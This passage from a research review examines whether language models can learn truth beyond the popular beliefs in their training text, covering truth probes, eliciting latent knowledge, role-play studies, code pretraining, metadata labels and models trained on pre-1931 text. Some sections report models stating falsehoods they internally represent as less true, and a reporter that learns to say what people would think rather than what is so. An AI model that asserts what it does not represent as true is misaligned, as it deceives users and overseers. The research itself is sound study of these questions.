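*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a truth signal can form without any differences in style. In its toy corpus, each text has four tokens and makes two statements, for example that France's capital is Paris and that Churchill's nationality is British. With probability ρ, both statements are correct. Otherwise, both attributes are random.

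The first statement therefore helps a model predict the second. If a text begins by giving France's capital as Rome, its claim about Churchill will probably be wrong too. Suppose a model has memorized all the facts. If it ignores the first statement, it should give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. If it checks the first statement, it can be almost certain of the correct attribute in a true text and spread its probability over all the attributes in a false one. When there are many possible attributes, checking lowers its average loss on the second attribute by

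ρ · log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) · log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

The entropy of whether a text is true is 1 bit if half the texts are true, 0.47 bits if 90% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the small models learned to check whether a text was true. They memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but a linear probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches.

The larger Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, also responds to false context. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of the next sentence a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting its activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences, so this difference in activations affects what the model writes.

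The explanation requires false statements to cluster in real text, and the evidence for that is weaker. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found pairs of events labeled "certainly false" in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this kind usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike and a march were both called off would count as a cluster of false statements.

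For popular errors, the bigger limitation is that the true attribute in the toy corpus is by definition the one that appears most often with its subject. The false attributes are random errors, whereas a myth is a coherent one. If 90% of texts said that births rise at full moon, a model that learned truth this way would attach its truth signal to the myth.

### True, or widely believed?

Researchers call a pattern like the one in Llama 3 a truth direction. A linear probe along this direction scores true statements higher than false ones. In Llama 3, such a probe classified simple statements as true or false with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. In other studies, probes trained on some subjects also worked on new ones, which suggests that they detect something more general than individual facts.

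In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, however, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models on three new datasets and report that common probes don't give a reliable truth direction that transfers between settings. Sometimes the probes did worse than asking the model directly. The paper also reports a third signal, for statements that are neither true nor false, so a low truth score may not mean that the model represents a statement as false.

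A probe that works perfectly on ordinary facts might still be detecting something other than truth. The table gives an example of each combination of truth and popularity.

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | The capital of France is Paris | Most girls in low-income countries finish primary school |
| False | Breaking a mirror brings bad luck | The capital of France is Rome |

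Researchers usually train and test probes on statements like the two about France. A probe that detects whether a statement is true and one that detects whether it is widely believed give the same scores on these statements, and their scores differ only for the girls and the mirror.

A probe might also read the model's own best guess, which can be wrong without being popular. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements don't reliably identify errors in a model's own answers. Their scores do predict whether the model will retract an answer, so they may track what the model believes when it answers. Such a probe could show whether a model that repeats a popular error also believes it, provided researchers could tell that the probe was tracking the model's belief and not what people commonly say.

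### What happens when a model plays Darwin

One dataset partly separates truth from belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures and five typical members of past societies. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have believed that an invisible ether carries light waves. All the statements are false today, so only the character's belief varies.

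The role-play changed what the models said far more than it changed the truth probe's scores. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in each character's voice, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 identified itself as the character 98% of the time. The probe's scores are scaled so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Errors that the character would have believed scored 0.43, only 0.05 more than before the training, while true statements that the character would have accepted scored 0.86.

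The model behaved similarly when challenged. The researchers had it state one of the character's false beliefs, then told it that many experts disagreed. It defended the false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true ones. It often backed down while still speaking as the character.

This is the best evidence here that a model can write a falsehood fluently while internally representing it as less true than facts. It fits the view that a model can imitate a believer without holding the belief. But the researchers trained the model to play a part, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens when a model repeats a myth without playing a part.

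Other kinds of training moved the scores more. A more intensive method of character training raised the score for the character's errors by 0.12, and the model then defended those errors 62% of the time. Training on harmful material such as bad medical advice raised the score by 0.28 for false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities. So the representation a probe reads in a finished chatbot may differ from the one pretraining produced.

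Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate errors a character would have believed from errors the character would have rejected. This probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe was not simply detecting what people once believed.

That doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe tracks what people believe now. Today's books and websites mostly say that there is no such ether, so a probe that tracks what is widely believed today would also give Darwin's belief a low score. The researchers acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of belief.

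TruthfulQA contains current myths, and Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning suggests that models have some general way to favor the true answer over the popular one. But the models might do this just by answering as a science columnist would, and the team's probe predicted only whether the model was about to answer truthfully. A more direct test would train a truth probe on ordinary facts and apply it to Gapminder's questions. Researchers would also have to check what most of the training text says on each subject.

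### Reporting what is so and reporting what a person would think

The difficulty with probes is an example of a more general problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and two colleagues described in 2021. Suppose developers train a reporter, a system that answers questions by reading another model's internal state, and reward it whenever its answer matches the one people give. The reporter could learn to report what the model's internal state indicates is true, or it could learn to report what a person would think. Both approaches give the same answers on every question that people answer correctly, so the training doesn't favor the first over the second.

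A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and its labels come from people too. Adding statements about popular errors to its training data would penalize a probe that tracks public opinion, but only for errors that someone has already discovered. Writers have usually corrected those errors in print, so the probe could learn to predict what a fact-checker would say. Such a probe would be right about the broken-mirror superstition but wrong about an error that fact-checkers share.

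When a claim bears on records, an intervention could help show whether a probe has found something the model uses to predict those records or its representation of what people say. In the invented world where births don't rise at full moon, a probe might find a direction for the claim that they do. Researchers could push a base model's activations along this direction while it predicts the maternity ward's log. If it then predicted 24 births on full-moon days instead of 20, the direction would be part of what it uses to predict births. If only its predictions of forum posts changed, the probe would probably have found the model's representation of what people say.

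## Does adding code and data to training improve answers in ordinary prose?

Researchers can also test for carry-over by changing the training corpus and seeing which answers change. Most of these experiments vary the amount of code, which developers already include in their corpora. Code is partly grounded, so what a model learns from it might also help with prose.

### Swapping prose for code

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each and varied the share of code from 0% to 100%. They tested reasoning with 11 benchmarks, on tasks such as completing a sentence or judging whether one statement follows from another. They tested factual recall with two sets of general-knowledge questions. The table shows the changes relative to the model trained without code.

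| Share of code | Reasoning | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | No clear loss | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

The percentages are relative, so a gain of 3.4% would raise a score of 30 to about 31. Every extra token of code replaced a token of prose, so the models may have recalled fewer facts just because their training data contained fewer.

The order of the training text mattered too. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens of mostly prose did 8.8% better on reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of prose. In another test, finishing training with a smaller set of high-quality text raised factual recall by 10.1% when a fifth of the set was code, and by 3.1% when it contained no code. Code presumably holds few answers to trivia questions, so it probably helped the model learn or retrieve facts it had read elsewhere.

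Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, ran one set of experiments that replaced prose with code and another that added code to the prose. In the second set, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of prose, and some also trained on up to an equal amount of code. The models had 374 million parameters, and the researchers trained five on each mix, from different random starting points.

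Going from no code to equal parts code and prose in the training data raised accuracy on five-digit arithmetic from about 19% to 39%, according to a line fitted to the results. Accuracy on general knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, fell from about 24% to 19%, even though the amount of prose stayed the same. But the general knowledge scores are close to guessing, and the researchers singled out this task because its scores fell. Across all the multiple-choice tasks, more code produced some large gains and made the effects more uneven, but didn't significantly change the average.

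Petty and colleagues also trained the models further to rewrite sentences. Models pretrained on more code did better at turning an English sentence into a logical formula, but worse at turning an active English sentence into a passive one. So the skill they gained from code helped mainly when the output resembled code.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in models with 1 billion parameters. Raising the share of code from 25% to 45% lowered accuracy on common sense and on judging what follows from a statement, but it brought the models' confidence more into line with their performance. On the second task, the correlation between confidence and performance rose from −0.32 to 0.26, but it was −0.64 at 35% code, so the improvement may be partly chance.

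### Tracing an answer to its documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked in the other direction. They started from a model's answers and estimated which training documents had made them more likely. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare, but this is far too expensive. They used an approximation called an influence function:

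influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. H describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. The product −H⁻¹ · ∇L estimates how the weights would shift if document x counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇f converts that shift into a change in the log-probability of the answer.

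The researchers scored 5 million documents by their influence on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple maths questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For each question, the researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
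|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Maths problems with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |

For the maths problems, the influential documents tended to show a method. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with the others too, but this was not true of the factual questions. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common near the top of the rankings as chance would predict. But StackExchange and other code sources were also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely.

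Ruis and colleagues scored only a small sample of the training text, so the maths answers might depend on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely because, when they searched part of the sample, they found documents containing steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, and those documents had little influence.

These results suggest that a model's answer to a factual question like "Are more babies born at full moon?" will depend mostly on documents that state an answer. Learning to calculate averages from code would help if the model had the ward's log in its prompt, but the skill doesn't supply the figures. The researchers didn't trace any popular errors, but their method could help show whether a correct answer came from debunking text or from tables.

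### Practice before prose

Some recent studies train a model on abstract data before any ordinary text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses data from simple algorithms and formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Although this data made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training text, models with up to 1.3 billion parameters then reached the same loss on web prose with 55% of the usual data, on code with 67% and on informal maths with 86%.

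Nested brackets contain no facts about births or mirrors, so training on them can only have given the models a skill or a better starting point for learning. But a lower loss on web prose doesn't show that a model favors true statements over false ones, because a model that learns to predict web prose sooner will also learn to predict the myths in it sooner.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) searches for programs that generate useful training data. The study took the best program from each method it compared, used it to train a new network for 60,000 steps, and then gave every network the same 10,000 steps of further training. Training new networks for equal time matters because the search itself trains some networks for much longer than others. A network that skipped the first stage ended with a perplexity 0.486 higher on collections of prose and code. Perplexity is a measure based on the loss, and lower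 is better. The study's other tests were puzzles, such as planning how to rearrange a stack of blocks.

Execution traces, which record a program's steps, are a more grounded kind of training data. *CWM* reports that adding them to training helped on later tasks, but that more research is needed to get such benefits consistently across tasks.

One obstacle may be that traces look nothing like prose. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a model on raw traces could hinder generalization and make it forget other kinds of reasoning. Its method therefore uses a language model to rewrite each trace as the thoughts of a person working through the program, while keeping the recorded values. The equivalent for the ward's log would be to add a paragraph that works out the average number of births at full moon. That paragraph would state the answer,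 so a model trained on it would no longer be inferring the answer from the records alone.

*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) separates skills from facts more clearly. Its training text describes relationships between people, and its questions require following several in a row, for example to find the sister of someone's teacher. One part of the text states every relationship as a plain fact, and the other gives worked examples of following a chain. The researchers left some relationships out of the worked examples and then asked questions that needed them. Models trained on a mixture of facts and examples did better than models trained on either alone.

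The models had learned a skill from some facts and applied it to other facts they had read only as plain statements. A model would need to do something similar to combine facts about the heart and conclude that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack. But the facts in this experiment were already written as sentences, and no other text contradicted them.

None of these studies of code and synthetic exercises includes a test of popular misconceptions among its main results. Petty and colleagues drew on a collection of 204 tasks, but none of the tasks they discuss individually is about misconceptions. So a model could show the same gains and still repeat the myths in its training data.

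### Labeling each text with its source

Developers could also leave the texts unchanged and label each one with its source. The experiment with random tags showed that models can learn which sources to rely on even when training isn't designed to teach this, but explicit labels could make it easier.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a simple version by putting the site's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document for the first 90% of training. They calculated the loss only on the document, so the model could use the address to predict the text but didn't have to predict the address. For the last 10%, they removed the addresses so that the model would also learn to work without them. Users could still add an address to a prompt, even an invented one.

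A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests after this training, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of text without labels. The second model needed 50% more text to catch up. Without the last stage of this training, the average fell to 50.3% when the prompt had no address.

Labels could also change a model's answers after training. On common-sense questions, the labeled model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, but 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the address affected only which knowledge from training the model used.

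The model may not have learned which sites are reliable. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%, so the labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful groups, or may just organize the corpus better without learning anything about quality, but they don't know which is right.

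Allen-Zhu and Li had already run a test on artificial text in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. As Gao and colleagues describe it, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed invented biographies with unrelated text and put a special token at the start of each biography, much like a website's domain name. The model then memorized more of the biographies. They argued that the token helped the model recognize a high-quality source. The unrelated text didn't contradict the biographies, so the test shows which text a model remembers, but not which of two conflicting claims it accepts.

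Labels may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages with known rules, some with labels and some without. The models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were reading from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. Questions about popular errors are often short and unlabeled, so the same weakness may affect them.

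### Labels and popular misconceptions

One of the ten tests Gao and colleagues used, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The table shows the scores by model size and by the web corpus used for training.

| Model and corpus | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 38.9% |
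| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 35.0% |

Labels raised the score on all three corpora at 1.6 billion parameters but lowered it slightly at all the other model sizes. Each figure comes from a single training run, and on a test this small, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Only the gain on C4 is clearly larger than that.

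A higher score on this test also doesn't mean that a model has learned more. The model trained with labels throughout and then tested without them scored 41.0%, above every score in the table, but it did worse than the ordinary model on all nine other tests.

As the ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on DCLM, a modern, heavily filtered corpus, its average score on all ten tests rose from 48.7% after 16 billion tokens to 55.7% after 160 billion. Over the same period, its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% to 35.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' argument that a model repeats popular errors more often as it gets better at predicting text. The labeled model's TruthfulQA score fell less, to 38.5%.

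When the researchers then added the invented address www.factcheckfun.com to the TruthfulQA prompts, the labeled model's score rose by 1.6 points and the score of the model trained without labels rose by 1.9. Both gains are small, and there is no sign that training with labels made the model more responsive to a request for checked facts.

Even a label that worked perfectly would only direct the model to one source's answer. If the prompt contains Wikipedia's address, the best prediction is what a Wikipedia article would say. The label makes the model more likely to correct a myth that Wikipedia's editors have corrected, but a model that predicts Wikipedia well will also repeat any myth the editors believe.

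## Can a model be right where the writers it learned from were all wrong?

Naming a good source in the prompt doesn't help if every source is wrong. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a thought experiment from the writer Adam Mastroianni. Suppose someone in ancient Greece had built a brilliant AI, trained it on everything people then knew, and asked it how to land on the moon. Mastroianni expects it would have answered that landing there is impossible because the moon is a god.

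A correct answer from the Greek AI would have been strong evidence of carry-over, because nobody had yet written a correction for it to repeat. Researchers can approximate this by asking a model about unpublished results, or by training it only on text from before a discovery.

### Real and altered abstracts

BrainBench, described in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), tests whether models can predict findings in neuroscience. Each question pairs a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a copy in which the result is different. Human experts pick the version they think is real. Researchers count the version with the lower perplexity, and so the lower loss, as the model's choice. In the paper's illustration, the two versions have perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173, or average losses of 0.54 and 1.12 bits per token. The test therefore measures the probabilities the model assigns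 to the text, which may not match the answer it would give if asked.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced the test and reported that models did better on it than the experts. A model tuned further on neuroscience papers did even better. Both models and experts were right more often when they were more confident.

These questions are easier than true forecasts because scientists write an abstract after they know the result. If an abstract opens with the question of why a drug fails to improve memory, it is unlikely to report an improvement, so the earlier sentences can reveal the answer. The experts' mistakes also may not reflect a shared false belief, since researchers often have no settled view of a result before the experiment. BrainBench is good evidence that models learn patterns from old papers that help them with new ones.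 It would be more direct evidence about popular errors if researchers separately scored the findings that contradicted most of the earlier literature.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* also found that models trained on reversed text did well on BrainBench. So a model can learn the useful patterns without reading a paper in the order a person would, though this result doesn't show what they are.

### How people will answer a survey

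Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to the material in each experiment, and the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions was the predicted effect. These predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training.

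This is impressive, but the task was to predict what people would say, and belief-dominated text is a good source on that. GPT-4 could therefore have done well here without being right about anything that most writers get wrong.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. Doubling every effect GPT-4 predicted would leave the correlation unchanged.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested the size directly. They used three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a study of 11 ways to change attitudes and behavior on climate. They compared the models with two standard regressions fitted to data from real participants. All errors are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

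| | Error in individual answers | Error in the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regressions | 23.0 and 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models' answers were almost as realistic as the regressions', but their errors on the effects were about twice as large. Suppose, for example, that average support for a policy is 71 without a message and 73 with it, and a model predicts 68 and 78. Each prediction is within five points, but the predicted effect is 10 instead of 2. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Showing the models how similar people had answered made the simulated answers more realistic but increased the error in the effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome.

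The models made their largest errors about what people did for the environment. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from values and beliefs to behavior. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly inferred behavior from attitudes. Writers may also assume that people who care about the climate will act on that concern. If so, the models repeated a common error, but the study didn't trace it to any training text.

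### Which AI experiment will work

The result of an AI experiment doesn't depend on what people think, so predicting it is closer to predicting a grounded record. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even with a program that looked up papers. The researchers also built a system for this task and tested it on unpublished projects.

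The paper treats the unmodified models' failure as a sign that researchers have to draw the ability out in the right way, which would mean the models already had it after pretraining. But training on the outcomes of past experiments can also teach a model something it never learned in pretraining, so better scores after such training don't show which explanation is right.

Later studies also suggest that records of past experiments help models predict the results of new ones. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned small models on comparisons of ideas with known outcomes, and these models matched or outperformed much larger ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records from nine research settings. Giving models knowledge drawn from real experiments raised the rank correlation between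 their predictions and new results in the same setting by 0.27. In tests on 13 models, this could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

Publication dates matter in such tests. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research problems taken from 30 papers, some of them published after the models' training data ended. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later papers. The later problems could have been harder for other reasons, but we would expect this drop if the models had read some of the earlier answers.

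### Models trained only on old text

In principle, training a model only on old text removes all modern corrections. The largest such model described so far is talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from library books. The paper also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946 that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens.

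Luo and colleagues asked several of these models about historical events before and after their cut-offs, and had a modern model judge the answers. The table shows how often a model gave correct details of an event before its cut-off, with and without the right year, and how often it gave correct details of a later event, which its training text shouldn't have covered. The figures for talkie and TypewriterLM come from versions trained further to answer questions.

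| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Earlier events, details and year | Earlier events, details | Later events, details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

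Most of these models answer poorly even about the past their training text covers, so their failure to make a discovery would not be surprising. The base version of talkie gave the right details and year for only 2.9% of earlier events, compared with 34.5% after further training. The base model therefore probably already contained much of the knowledge but could not yet express it in an answer. However, Levine and colleagues used Claude models as a judge and a conversation partner in that training, so modern influence could also have contributed to the improvement.

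### How later facts get in

Old books often contain newer text, such as a modern preface or a library's notes. To filter talkie's training data, Levine and colleagues used a program that removes documents containing words or phrases too modern for the period, but it missed some. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

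Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, but TypewriterLM had still learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to publications that libraries had catalogued under the year their series began. To avoid such errors, Ranke-4B's developers left out texts with doubtful dates and used the latest possible date for the others, as one of them, Daniel Göttlich, explained in *History LLMs*, a discussion started by iamwil (2025).

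The standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, according to the description of a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The related model comes from a stricter version trained without that text.

A few leaks hardly matter for imitating a person from 1913, but they matter much more for testing whether a model can reach a later discovery, because a single modern preface could state that discovery. Questions about a thousand famous events could easily miss such a leak.

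### What a model from 1930 expects

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports talkie's answers to questions about 2026. They described a Europe with a billion inhabitants, crisscrossed by iron railroads, and steamships that take ten days between London and New York. The answers also called a second world war unlikely because the nations had had enough of fighting, though they mentioned lingering hostility in Europe and a possible flashpoint between China and Japan.

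Ranke-4B's developers report something similar for their 1913 version. When they ask it about the gravest dangers to peace, it mentions tensions in the Balkans or Austro-German ambitions, because these appeared in newspapers of the time. Such answers may be good predictions of what a writer of the period would have said, but there is no sign that the models used trade figures or military statistics to forecast better than those writers did. Both models also reflect the people whose writing survives, who were more often members of an elite than ordinary people.

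Levine and colleagues tried to measure how well talkie predicts future events by calculating its loss on almost 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. The loss was higher for events after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. However, a description can have a high loss just because it contains new words, such as "television," even if the model could have predicted the event. A better test would give the model a description of a real event and an altered version in the same vocabulary, as BrainBench does with abstracts.

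The most interesting result is that talkie, trained only on text from before 1931, could write a few very simple Python functions. Levine and colleagues showed it some example functions and asked for new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The model had to apply a general idea, reversing an operation, to a kind of text it had never seen in training. But the prompt contained the examples it needed, and no training text contradicted the correct answer.

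### Attempts to reach later physics

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names the Machina Mirabilis project as a recent attempt at this kind of test. Levine and colleagues also suggest trying later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, but report no results for talkie.

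GPT-1900 has answered questions about physics that scientists of its period couldn't explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that receives evidence for effects such as radioactive decay and has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain them. This version scored 0.58 on the developers' test.

The score is poor evidence about pretraining, because the developers used reinforcement learning to get it. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards some of a model's answers, which makes similar answers more likely. Whoever chose the rewards already knew how physics had turned out. The prompt also specified which observations were important, and working that out was a large part of what physicists had to do. To test pretraining fairly, someone would have to ask the strict base model the same questions, without the rewards.

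Tools cause a similar problem. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that AI systems had solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (IO+, 2026) explains that the systems combined language models with Lean, a program that checks proofs. Such a system can propose many wrong proofs and keep the one that passes. This produces new and correct mathematics, but the checker supplies a test of truth that the next-token loss lacks.

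### Accurate tables and a motionless Earth

To see what pretraining could teach in an ideal case, imagine a corpus from a time when almost everyone believes that the Earth stands still. The grounded part consists of perfectly accurate tables that give each planet's direction in the sky every night. The belief-dominated part is commentary. In 99 of every 100 sentences that take a position on whether the Earth moves, the writer claims that it stands still, and in the other one the writer claims that it moves.

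Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it moves westward for some weeks. A model that assumed steady motion in a circle around the Earth would be wrong by as much as 41 degrees, so training on the tables strongly rewards learning a better rule. Suppose for simplicity that the planets' orbits are perfect circles. Let M and E be the positions of Mars and the Earth measured from the Sun. An observer on Earth sees Mars in the direction of M − E.

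The position of the Sun measured from the Earth is S = −E, so

M − E = M + S = S + M

These are the same sum, but each way of writing it corresponds to a different theory.

| Sum | Theory | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| M − E | Copernicus | The Earth and Mars both circle the Sun |
| M + S | Ptolemy, simplified | Mars moves on a small circle, whose center moves on a large circle around the Earth |
| S + M | Tycho Brahe | The Sun circles the Earth, and Mars circles the Sun |

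The tables determine how long each circle takes and how large one is relative to the other, since every theory needs these to predict the next entry. They can't determine whether the Earth moves, because all three theories predict the same direction every night. The difference in loss is therefore exactly zero, however many rows the corpus contains. In the ward's log, by contrast, the true explanation had a small advantage that kept growing.

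A probe couldn't settle the matter either. If it found S in the model's activations, it would also have found E, because E is S with the sign reversed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues showed with their orbit models that a network can predict positions almost perfectly without learning the law behind them. Here, even a network that had learned everything in the tables would have learned nothing that favors one theory over the other.

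A preference for simple rules would help a little. The same yearly circle S appears in the paths of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and a network could save capacity by representing it once. Copernicus and Tycho both use a single yearly motion for all the planets, while Ptolemy gives each planet its own circle. But this saving gives no reason to prefer Copernicus to Tycho. Krestnikov also had to withdraw his claim that models favor the truth more when the false alternative takes longer to describe.

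### More records, and records that mislead

Some other records would distinguish the theories. In Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so it should never look almost full. A table of its phases as seen through a telescope would count against his theory. It would fit the theories of Copernicus and Tycho equally well, because both give the planets the same positions relative to one another.

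Star positions could distinguish those two theories. If the Earth moves, the nearest stars should shift slightly over the year. The largest such shift is less than one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree), but the best tables made without telescopes were accurate only to about an arcminute, or 60 arcseconds, so they show no shift. A model could explain this with a motionless Earth, or with a moving Earth and extremely distant stars. Tycho thought such distances absurd, so accurate records could lead even a careful reader to the wrong theory.

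Mercury was a similar case. Its orbit differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers suggested that a hidden planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that an AI trained to reduce its errors would also have added a planet rather than rethink space and time, as The Decoder reports in *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that a theory can absorb small discrepancies through corrections, and that only a contradiction without limit forces scientists to adopt new principles. But if the corpus also contained records of astronomers looking for Vulcan and failing to find it, assuming the planet existed would make those records harder to predict.

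It is hard to test how current models would choose between such theories, because their training text already includes the outcome. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on five pairs of rival explanations, including relativity and the older ether theory. The model had to identify which explanation reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time when the prompt used the real names, but only 48% when the researchers disguised them. Guessing would give 50%. The model still recognized relativity in disguise from its formula. The test was small, with 60 trials in each condition, but the drop suggests that the model had mostly memorized the answers.

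### What would make the model say that the Earth moves?

In the imagined corpus, a base model that matches the commentary gives "the Earth stands still" a probability of 99%. If it instead gave "the Earth moves" a probability of 90%, its average loss would rise by 3.21 bits per sentence, and its loss on the tables would not fall to compensate.

The easiest way to get the minority view is to start the prompt like a book by one of the few dissenters. But this would work just as well for a minority that believed angels push the planets, because the model would be imitating the writer without using the accurate tables.

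The tables could matter indirectly if the dissenters also published better eclipse predictions. The experiment with random tags suggests that a model can learn to rely more on a source that has agreed with other evidence. A model might then give more weight to what the dissenters say about the Earth. But the dissenters might predict eclipses better only because they observe more carefully, and then the model would be right by luck.

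A more convincing route starts with new star tables, accurate enough to show the yearly shift. The loss would now reward the model for predicting that shift, but the model could still treat it as a small wobble that belongs to each star. To attribute the shift to the Earth's motion, the model would need an idea from elsewhere in the corpus, such as sailors' descriptions of how a coastline seems to slide past a moving ship, and would have to combine it with the tables through out-of-context inference.

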